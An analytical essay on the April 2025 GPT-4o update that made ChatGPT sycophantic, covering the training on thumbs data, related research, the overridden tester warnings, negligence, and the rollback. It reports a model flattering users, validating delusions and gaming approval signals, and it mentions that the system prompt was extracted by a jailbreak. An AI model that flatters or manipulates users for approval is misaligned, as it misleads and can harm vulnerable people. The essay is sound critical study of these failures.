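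where β is the strength of the push towards high scores. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model initially flatters 20% of the time and that β is 50. At w = 0.25 flattery trails by 0.05, and training cuts it to about 2% of answers. At w = 0.4 it leads by 0.04, and training raises it to about 65%. A developer pleased with the first mix would have had no sign of how close it was to the second. Real training is messier, with many more possible answers and signals that need not simply add up, so the example shows that OpenAI's explanation is coherent but not that it is correct.

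### What later experiments found

The closest public parallel to what OpenAI described is an experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then used its predictions as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and made three versions with the hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They tested each version with live users on at least a million prompts.

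The version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version trained without hearts, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the first version and 16% in the second, although the weight on helpfulness had not been reduced. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The responses became more cheerful. The most heavily optimised model also learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The program that predicted hearts seemed poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

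This supports two parts of OpenAI's diagnosis, that users' approval changed the model's manner and that other goals suffered even though the weights on those goals stayed the same. However, Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and a heart expresses more warmth than a thumbs-up. The paper also appeared only after the April update.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to search more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story. In all three categories, users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless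 responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of distortion, and found that picking the responses the model scored highest did not much change how often distortion occurred.

The contrast partly resembles the one OpenAI drew between a primary signal and raw user feedback. However, Anthropic's preference model was roughly neutral, whereas OpenAI said its primary signal had restrained sycophancy. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

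Shapira and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a primary reward signal always keeps sycophancy in check. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. These reward models were not trained on ChatGPT's thumbs data, so a developer can end up with a reward model that favors sycophantic responses without using such data.

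Language models that grade other models' answers are another possible source of the sycophancy, and one that OpenAI did not mention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for attractive qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement outright. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured not correcting users even when they had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with instructions that emphasised each of 20 qualities and with instructions that favoured the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the qualities and 36.9% when they favoured the opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble. But an update meant to improve a model's personality might well use instructions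 of this kind, and OpenAI has not said whether the April update did.

This research makes OpenAI's diagnosis plausible but does not confirm it. The diagnosis fits less well with a post, reproduced by Willison, in which Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the sycophantic personality while the April update was still in use. If the problem began with an earlier update, a reward signal that OpenAI added only in April could have made it worse but could not have started it.

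### Why approval is a poor measure of benefit

Users usually rate a reply within seconds of reading it, before they know how the advice will turn out, and they never see the franker answer they might have received. On 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

People mark a response down only once they realise that it has hurt them, as the Claude data illustrates. Ratings were well below average where users had already acted on the chatbot's words and expressed regret in the same conversation, but above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

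OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than whether people come back. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to use a sycophantic model again, even though it had made them less willing to repair a quarrel. At Meta, users who gave more hearts or thumbs-ups on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Han and colleagues treated this as evidence that hearts are a useful signal, but it may equally mean that a measure based on whether users return would have the same bias as hearts.

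Averages can also hide what happens to a few users, as OpenAI had acknowledged in its summary of its study with MIT. This would be true even if everyone rated responses wisely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version raises the thumbs-up rate from 80% to 82% for 999 of every 1,000 users but encourages a dangerous belief in the other one. Even if that user pressed thumbs-down every time, the overall rate would rise to 81.9%. A reward signal based on that average would push the model further in the same direction.

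Serious trouble does seem to be rare. In an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. Those figures can't be applied to ChatGPT, whose model and users were different. Hill and Valentino-DeVries concluded that OpenAI's changes to make ChatGPT appeal to more people had made it riskier for some of them. Their investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't isolate the April update, and a newspaper's list of cases can't show how common they are or what caused them, but it does show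 the kind of harm that an average rating would miss.

### Memory and the system prompt

ChatGPT's memory feature lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Willison had been suspicious of the feature for some time. Lambert explained that it is hard to test because a developer would have to invent users with realistic histories and could never cover them all.

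Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) have since tried something similar with real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. When the models also received a short profile distilled from a student's conversations, the sycophancy rate rose by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or for OpenAI's later GPT-5.1.

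For the three models affected by the profiles, the full conversations had a much smaller effect, of 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggested that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than any information about the student.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but more consistent effect with invented users. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average, when a matching profile came just before the question. The models included a version of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which had the largest increase, at 21 points. A profile that belonged to someone else made little difference, so the added length was not the cause.

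These results suggest that OpenAI's caveat about memory was too reassuring, but they do not show that memory was the main cause of what happened in April. OpenAI dealt with the problem by restoring an older model and reported no change to the memory feature. Memory could have made the new model's flattery more personal for some users, much as in the worked example, but it is unlikely to have caused the change in behavior alone.

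The system prompt was one of the first suspected causes. After the first emergency fix, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a "system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix, and found that the earlier one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI later said that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt since well before the update. An instruction that was already there can't by itself explain a sudden change. However, a model that had just learned to seek approval might have followed it more strongly than its predecessor did. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test this.

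### The dispute over training on user approval

Critics disagreed with OpenAI about what the mistake was. OpenAI thought that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was a sound training signal but had been combined wrongly with other signals. It called the data "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, thought the practice itself was misguided and would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one".

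Shear argued that when a model finds a shortcut to its reward, the harm depends on what the reward is for. A model that cheats at mathematical problems produces unsound answers, which is a limited problem, but a model rewarded for users' reactions learns to influence users in whatever way gets the reward. He also thought it impossible to set the balance between pursuing results and imitating good examples by hand for every situation at once, since conversations differ in how much of each they need. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, made the more modest claim that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

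The Meta experiment gives OpenAI some support. With a low weight on hearts, the model gained approval and became only modestly less helpful, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy balance. But its safety score fell about as much as in the more extreme version, and the share of responses containing "bye" nearly tripled, from 0.7% to 2%, though the researchers saw no obvious misbehaviour when they read the responses. Williams and colleagues had already shown, with simulated users, that such training can produce a model that behaves badly with a few susceptible users and well with almost everyone else. A developer can therefore believe it has found the right balance when it has only made the problem harder to detect.

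OpenAI's defence also applies only to thumbs-downs, which often do reveal a wrong answer or a broken feature. A thumbs-up doesn't necessarily reveal a good answer, and Lambert admitted that he had long wondered who presses the button. A developer could use thumbs-downs to find faults and leave thumbs-ups out of the reward. Even that would carry some risk, since people also mark down unwelcome truths. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

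Developers could keep the signal and offset its bias. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. The correction subtracts a penalty whenever the model endorses a false belief. They prove that it works in theory but did not train a model with it. It also depends on a program that can reliably recognise undue agreement, and such a program would have difficulty with faint praise or a tactful omission. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, as did OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman, whom Lambert quoted, that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, which is always the case with thumbs data.

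This evidence supports Lowe's warning more than Shear's prediction. Training on approval does not have to produce flattery, but a developer can balance the approval signal only if it measures sycophancy during training.

According to Lambert, a surprising number of respected figures in the field believed that OpenAI had intended the change and reversed it only because users objected. He considered it a simple error of training and evaluation, and reported that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention at all. His evidence was what those people had told him, which supports his view but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI did want people to like the new personality, and it used a crude measure of whether they did. Those two facts are enough to explain the result without any plan to flatter users.

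### What outsiders cannot check

The natural way to test OpenAI's diagnosis is to retrain the April update several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure how sycophantic each version is. If the flattery disappeared without the thumbs signal but persisted without each of the other changes, that would come close to proving the diagnosis. OpenAI could run this experiment, at some expense, but its published account includes no such comparison. Nobody else can run it, because OpenAI has not released the model, the thumbs data, the relative weights of the reward signals or a description of the primary signal, and has not said whether the reinforcement learning included examples with users' memories attached.

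*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the episode as one whose cause "was not obvious even to OpenAI". It recommends that developers keep system documentation and activity logs and give investigators access to them on request, because voluntary AI incident databases rarely contain such material. Privacy is a fair reason for OpenAI not to publish its users' ratings and conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold the results of any tests it has run on the separate changes, or the weight it gave to those ratings.

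## The decision to release the update

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, tested those on some users, and chose the version that users liked most, which became known as HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI has not said who gave the final approval or what scores a candidate needed, and Georgetown Law listed both as open questions in July 2025.

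### The checks before release

On 2 May OpenAI described four kinds of check that a candidate model went through. None of them tested for sycophancy.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" | OpenAI mentions no such power |
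| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experts who knew the Model Spec well | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Only if the people deciding agreed |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly the harm a malicious user could do with the model | High scores, by the *New York Times* account | Yes |
| A/B test | Thumbs data, preferences between paired answers, patterns of use | Users liked it | No formal power, but it decided the matter |

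The offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions, and OpenAI used the scores as a rough guide to how useful the model would be. The evaluations covered personality, and OpenAI said the behaviour tests in particular had looked good. A personality test that gives points for warmth could easily give a flattering model a high score, but OpenAI has not published the tests, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

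OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were designed mainly for users who want to hurt other people. The April update usually put the users themselves at risk. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but a model can answer those properly and still applaud a user who cheerfully says they have stopped their medication, because the message doesn't look like a crisis. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented things as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected the April update to be "fairly subtle".

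The A/B test strongly favoured HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, which had by then become an important measure for the product team. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had just trained the model to win thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to judge the training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would pass such a test because of that flaw.

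Choosing among several candidates made this worse. Suppose the candidates differ in real quality and in how much they flatter, and both affect users' ratings equally. If OpenAI picks the highest-rated candidate, on average half of the winner's lead will come from flattery, even if nobody rewarded flattery in training. The A/B test therefore worked partly as a second round of training on user approval.

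The A/B test was also too small to detect rare harm. If nobody in a group of n people suffers a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. OpenAI said only that a "small number" of users took part. If there were 100,000, and the company had checked on every one and found nobody seriously harmed, it could have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, about 15,000 of 500 million users would be seriously harmed.

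Of the four checks, only hands-on testing had much chance of finding the fault. OpenAI said its purpose was to "catch issues that automated evals or A/B tests might miss".

### Two accounts of what the testers said

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Some had also said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model.

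Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers belonged to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found that HH felt off. The model was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures than to the team's impression when it decided to release the update.

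The two accounts also differ on the order of events. OpenAI lists hands-on testing before the A/B test, while the newspaper places it afterwards. OpenAI's list may not be strictly chronological, but the difference matters a little. If the testers raised their doubts before the A/B test, the company could say that it then tried the update on users and the results were reassuring. If the doubts came afterwards, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won the A/B test, and the people deciding had a reason to want the testers to be wrong.

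Both accounts could be literally true. The team could have been discussing sycophancy on Slack, which isn't part of a formal test report, while nobody "explicitly flagged" it in testing. A complaint about over-the-top language also concerns tone and style. It is quite possible that the testers described flattery and that whoever wrote or read the summary treated it as a matter of taste.

The two accounts differ greatly on what the decision-makers knew. In OpenAI's account, they knew that some experts were uneasy but not why. In the newspaper's account, the team responsible for judging the model's tone had correctly identified the fault before the launch, and the decision-makers either heard about it and went ahead or didn't hear because they hadn't asked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say who read the channel.

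Both sources have a stake in how the decision is judged. OpenAI had little reason to invent its admission that it ran no sycophancy test and overrode its own experts. Its phrase about explicit flagging deserves less trust because it is the only part that limits what the company admits it knew. The employees were recalling events from about six months earlier, some with OpenAI's approval and some anonymously, and members of Model Behavior had an interest in having been right. Three people described the channel, so it is fairly likely to have existed, but less is known about its date and who read it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 on subjects that included sycophancy. Records produced in response could settle these questions if they include the Slack messages, which carry dates and names.

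In both accounts, the people who decided to release the update knew there was an objection but gave more weight to the A/B test. The accounts differ on how clear the objection was.

### The missing sycophancy test

A sycophancy test would have taken few resources to build. Outsiders built two within a week of the release. Thacker and a friend published one on 30 April in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025). It checks whether a model endorses irrational beliefs, mirrors paranoid thinking or fails to push back when users are self-destructive. According to VentureBeat (2025), a developer called Tim Duffy made the other, "syco-bench". Amateur tests made in a hurry are crude. One of Thacker's sample questions is whether your tone of voice matters when you talk to plants, and a model that wrongly agreed would pose little danger. But OpenAI had far more staff and money, and according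 to the *New York Times* it had already started work on such tests.

It is harder to say whether a test would have worked. Two weeks after the release, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but asked what they would have shown (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*).

Some sycophancy tests would have missed the April update's most conspicuous fault, which was unearned praise. *FIGS* (2026) describes one such test, SycEval, in which a model answers questions about mathematics and medicine and then faces increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The test records only whether the answer changes between right and wrong, so a model that kept to its answer while telling the user they were a genius would pass. For their own study, Yang and colleagues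 used separate tests for giving way on facts, repeating the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. Only the last comes close to measuring what ChatGPT's users were complaining about.

The public test that looks most suitable could also have missed the problem. Sharma and colleagues had measured whether a model's comments on a poem became kinder when the user claimed to like it. That comparison detects a model that adjusts its praise to the user, but a model that praises every poem lavishly, whether or not the user says they like it, would show almost no difference and might seem consistent. To detect this, OpenAI would have had to compare the new model's praise with the March version's, which it could have done using the same poems.

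Test results also depend on whether the model is reached through the app or the API, the connection that programmers and most automated tests use. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations about delusions and conspiracies with GPT-4o through both. The model showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API. In the app, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For the later GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. An automated test can therefore be badly wrong, in either direction, about what users will meet. The human graders also agreed only moderately with each other, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight kinds of behaviour. OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, can automate tests of exactly what its users will get, so the difference between the app and the API is less of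 an excuse for the company than the disagreement among graders.

The April update's sycophancy, however, was not subtle. VentureBeat quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that GPT-4o had been "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Asking the old and updated versions to assess fifty terrible business plans would very probably have shown a difference. It seems fair to say that a sensible test had at least an even chance of catching the fault, and that a narrow test of factual answers had a much smaller one.

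A sycophancy test result would also have needed to carry some weight in the release decision. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception that seldom blocked a release, and a sycophancy score could have become one more figure to weigh against a successful A/B test. But it would have given the testers a measurement to support their objection, making it much harder for anyone at the company to call that objection subjective.

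### Overriding the testers

Willison (2025) thought that the "biggest miss" was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testing. Without giving the testers a veto, OpenAI could have taken a few days to ask them which replies had bothered them, and then compared the new model's replies in a few hundred conversations with the March version's replies to the same messages. This would have taken some staff time and briefly delayed an update for which the company has never mentioned a deadline.

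The weight the testers' objections deserved depends on how often the testers were wrong, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Experts who spend their days thinking about a chatbot's personality may well dislike most changes to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 updates in 100 are seriously flawed, and that testers object to 9 of those 10 and to 27 of the other 90. An objection then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 25%, since 9 of the 36 objections are right. A 25% chance would easily justify a closer look at the update, but not abandoning it.

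The A/B result should have done little to lower that figure. If users like 95% of good updates and 90% of those flawed by pleasing people too much, a good A/B result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 25% to 24%. The people who decided to release the update seem to have treated users' approval as an answer to the testers. That approval would have been good evidence against a complaint that people would find the new personality annoying, but it was almost no evidence against a complaint that the model validated people too much. If OpenAI didn't know which complaint the testers meant, it needed to ask them before relying on the A/B result.

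A closer look would probably have confirmed the fault. According to the newspaper, the team had already identified the problem, so the people deciding on the release only needed to listen to the explanation. According to OpenAI, the testers had a feeling they couldn't quite put into words, and reading conversations side by side is a good way to work out how to describe such a feeling. OpenAI could then, without abandoning the update, have changed the system prompt or reduced the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and tried again.

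### Training on thumbs data without a safeguard

The fair criticism of OpenAI is that it added thumbs data to the training without anything to offset the bias towards flattery. Some critics go further and blame it for using the data at all. A safeguard can require very little data by the standards of a company like OpenAI. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports training two small models on 1,000 pairs of answers to trivia questions to teach them not to give way to the user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other.

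The effect of such a safeguard on GPT-4o is much less certain. The tests used small models and factual questions, and the part of the model that produced the sycophancy was still there after the training. Adler had a similar worry, warning that a developer who trains a model not to flatter might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious" (quoted in Goldman, 2025). Such subtler flattery would have been worse for users than that of the April update, which was at least easy to spot.

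A safeguard against sycophancy can also make a model reject correct suggestions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how readily models accept a suggestion from the user and from a more credible source. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 followed it 78% of the time. But Opus accepted the more credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, and rejected suggestions even when that source was right. People who ask a chatbot to check its work would quickly notice this.

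Taken alone, this is therefore the weakest charge against OpenAI. A reasonable developer could have tried thumbs data in April 2025 and doubted whether the available remedies would do more good than harm, but it would have measured the result. A routine update can greatly raise or lower sycophancy, and a developer can't tell in advance which will happen. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that sycophancy fell roughly tenfold when Meta revised the final training of its Llama model, but rose 3.6-fold when another developer revised a smaller model.

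### Full release in two days

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It could have given the update to 5% of users and waited a week. The company had just run an A/B test, so it already knew how to serve two versions at once. The main drawback would have been that the other 95% got the improvements in science and coding a week later.

A slower release would have limited the harm without preventing it. Releasing the update to five per cent of 500 million people would still have exposed 25 million to a faulty model. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have noticed the problem, because the people in the A/B test had the same model and the company heard nothing alarming from them.

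The A/B tests most likely missed the sycophancy because OpenAI was counting clicks. In such a test, users press a thumb or pick one of two answers, and the company looks at the totals. Once everyone had the update, users posted whole conversations in public, where anyone could see what was wrong with them. Releasing the update to 25 million users first would surely have produced such posts too, within days. That precaution would probably have worked if somebody at OpenAI was reading the posts. OpenAI released the update late in the week, and the weekend was a poor time to discover a problem.

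### Putting numbers on the precautions

Hand's test from *Carroll Towing* compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. For a product with many users, the value of a precaution is roughly

V = N × p × L × e

where N is the number of users, p is the chance that the update seriously harms any one of them, L is the cost of one such harm, and e is the chance that the precaution catches the fault in time. The value of p has to be the one that a careful person would have estimated before the launch, so it includes the chance that the update was perfectly fine.

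In this example, only the number of users, 500 million, is real. Each user has a one in ten million chance of serious harm, each harm costs $1 million, and a test catches the fault half the time. The update would be expected to seriously harm 50 people, at a cost of $50 million, so the test would be worth $25 million. If the chance of serious harm were one in a billion, the expected number of people harmed would be 0.5, and the same test would be worth $250,000.

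Nobody knows which of those probabilities is more accurate, and whether some precautions were worth taking depends on the answer. The formula can instead be solved for the probability of harm at which each precaution becomes worth taking.

| Precaution | Invented cost | Chance of working | Worth taking if the risk per user exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sycophancy test | $50,000 | 50% | 1 in 5 billion |
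| A two-week delay to investigate the testers' complaint | $5 million | 50% | 1 in 50 million |
| Abandoning the update | $100 million | 100% | 1 in 5 million |

At one in ten million, OpenAI should have run the test and investigated the complaint, but it need not have abandoned the update. At one in a billion, it should still have run the test but could reasonably have skipped the delay. A serious harm may cost much more than $1 million. US government agencies value a prevented death at over $10 million, and using that figure has the same effect as making the harm ten times as likely.

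Some evidence about the size of the risk came later, when OpenAI examined a sample of conversations from after August 2025 and estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Applied to April's 500 million users, that would be 350,000 people. If the update seriously harmed one user in ten million, it harmed 50 people, or one for every 7,000 in that group. A risk of one in a billion would mean one for every 700,000, which seems optimistic for a model that told people they were divine messengers. But the 0.07% comes from a later period and counts people who were unwell, whether or not a chatbot had made them worse, and nobody has measured how often flattery causes or worsens such illness.

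OpenAI did not have that estimate in April, though it could have made one using the classifiers from its study with MIT. A developer that hasn't tried to estimate a risk is in a poor position to argue that the risk was too small to act on.

### The case for a reasonable error

OpenAI has a respectable defence. It used all four kinds of check in its process. Three gave good results, and the fourth produced an objection that, by the company's account, was only a feeling about style. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and the problem seems to have come from a combination that nobody had tried before. No ready-made standard test was available. Even after the withdrawal, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company was looking for a more "objective" and scalable way to measure sycophancy, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). Jang also said that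 some users had enjoyed the outgoing new personality and found it useful for brainstorming.

The objections probably seemed routine at the time. People who release software often hear vague objections, and most come to nothing. A company that stopped every release an expert had a bad feeling about would struggle to improve its products, and users would lose the updates that were fine. Most consumer businesses would praise a manager who chose the measured preferences of real users over a colleague's taste.

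The good metrics support this defence less than they seem to. None of the three favourable checks could have detected the fault, so passing them was not evidence of its absence. A landlord who has had the wiring, roof and drains inspected has been careful about those things, but he can't cite the reports in his defence when a tenant is poisoned by a gas boiler that nobody inspected.

The novelty of the combination is a weak defence, since OpenAI routinely merged changes that had been tested separately. The lack of a standard measure of sycophancy is a better one, but it would excuse a poor test or a misleading result, not the failure to run any test for a behaviour that the company's Model Spec forbade and that its staff had been discussing in this model.

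The claim that the testers' objection was vague is the part of the defence that depends most on facts still in dispute. If the testers said only that the model felt slightly off, many competent managers would have made the same mistake of going ahead. Even so, OpenAI employed the testers to notice what the figures would miss, and a manager could have asked them to be more specific. If they said that the model was sycophantic, this part of the defence fails.

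The missing test therefore makes a strong case for negligence, whichever account is true. The decision to override the testers makes a fairly strong case if OpenAI's own account is right, and a very strong one if the newspaper's is. The rapid release was careless mainly because the experts' unresolved objection gave OpenAI a particular reason to go slowly. These points concern only breach, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the update caused an injury.

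### Whether overriding a warning is reckless

Recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk. Someone who hears a warning and proceeds is closer to recklessness than someone who never thought of the danger, but may still fall well short of it if they considered the warning and had a good reason to disagree.

To call the people at OpenAI who decided to release the update reckless, one would have to show that they knew HH was sycophantic and that they knew a sycophantic model could seriously hurt people. If they read the Slack channel, they may have known the first, but the channel is not evidence that they knew the second. In April 2025 a person could know that a chatbot flattered users too much and think of it as an embarrassment. The Model Spec's examples of sycophancy were about a haiku and a question on politics. The best evidence on the second point is the strange emails that Altman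 and other leaders had received in March, but nothing public shows that anybody connected them with the testers' complaint.

On the present evidence, the release looks like fairly serious negligence, but recklessness is unproven. That would change if messages showed that a senior person had been told the model was validating delusions and had launched it anyway for the sake of daily use.

A failure to look for an obvious danger should count at least as heavily as a failure to act on a vague report of it. OpenAI ignored its testers' warning, but it had let them object and told the public that they did. A rival with no hands-on testing would have had no warning to ignore. If courts and critics treat OpenAI as worse than that rival, developers will learn to employ fewer testers and write less down.

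### Knowledge divided among teams

Different researchers and executives at OpenAI already knew about different warnings when the Model Behavior team added its own about HH. Perhaps no single person at the company knew enough to be alarmed.

American law generally treats what employees learn through their work as known to their employer. In 1987, a federal appeals court went further. It upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. Later courts have been reluctant to find a guilty intention by adding together what several innocent employees knew. That reluctance makes sense, because someone must be aware of a risk to consciously disregard it, and if four employees each know a quarter of the facts, none of them may be aware of the whole risk.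 Divided knowledge is therefore a good defense against a charge of recklessness.

OpenAI admitted that it had research under way on mirroring and emotional reliance, but that this work was not yet part of how it approved a release. That separation is a poor answer to a charge of negligence, which depends on what a reasonable company would have known. OpenAI had set up the separation itself and could have ended it at any time. A reasonable company arranges for warnings to reach the people who decide. Here that might have meant a single afternoon's meeting before the launch, with a written note of the testers' objection and somebody present who had worked on the study with MIT.

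Blame falls differently on the individuals involved. The expert testers did their job by raising concerns, though they might have done so more forcefully. An engineer who added one well-tested change had little reason to suspect a problem with the combined update. More of the responsibility lies with whoever heard that the testers were uneasy and didn't find out why, and with the leaders who had approved a process that could block a launch if the model helped malicious users, but not if it misled the person using it.

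## Four days in use and the return to the March version

OpenAI began giving users the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about flattery, and Altman soon accepted the criticism. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) dates his first acknowledgement to the Friday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), whose original text dates from Saturday 26 April, quotes him as saying that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering excessively) and reports that he promised a fix.

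OpenAI later wrote that it spent two days monitoring early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the model was clearly falling short. The chief executive therefore knew about the flattery for roughly two days before the company changed anything, though he may have considered it a matter of taste until worse examples appeared.

On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised some fixes that day and others during the week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had already decided to drop HH and go back to the March version. Late that night it replaced the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began the rollback, and the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong.

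OpenAI spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Altman said free users were back on the older version and paying users would follow later in the day. Lambert estimated that the episode lasted about three and a half days, but a paying user who received the update on Thursday and lost it on Tuesday evening would have had it for nearly five days.

### The emergency instructions

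OpenAI did not publish the old or the new system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) uses copies that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing. The texts are probably genuine, because OpenAI later commented on one of the leaked phrases without disowning it, although a model can invent its instructions when asked for them.

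In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as a conversation went on, and to show "genuine curiosity". In the replacement, OpenAI dropped that passage and told the model to "engage warmly yet honestly", to be direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Because the same edit removed an instruction to imitate the user and added a ban on flattery, it is impossible to say which change did more good.

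It is also unclear how much they helped together. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI called the new prompt an "antidote" on Monday, but said only that the model should now be "slightly better". Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, explained that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and no prompt can switch it off. OpenAI evidently agreed, since it was already replacing the model.

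### What ChatGPT told people

People who were testing or mocking the model prompted most of its famous replies, but the screenshots often spread without that context.

The best-documented example is ChatGPT's reply to a plan to sell excrement on a stick. A Reddit user posted the reply along with the prompt, so that anyone could try it. As Willison quotes it, the reply called the idea "genius" and said the user had "clearly thought through every critical piece", including production and safety. The poster said it also recommended spending $30,000. VentureBeat (2025) describes the plan as a gag, so probably nobody was going to invest savings in it.

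Other tests were just as playful. One user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that this was not "wrong" but "just revealing". CNN (2025) called the scenario clearly made up. Another user asked in deliberately misspelled English what his IQ was, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145.

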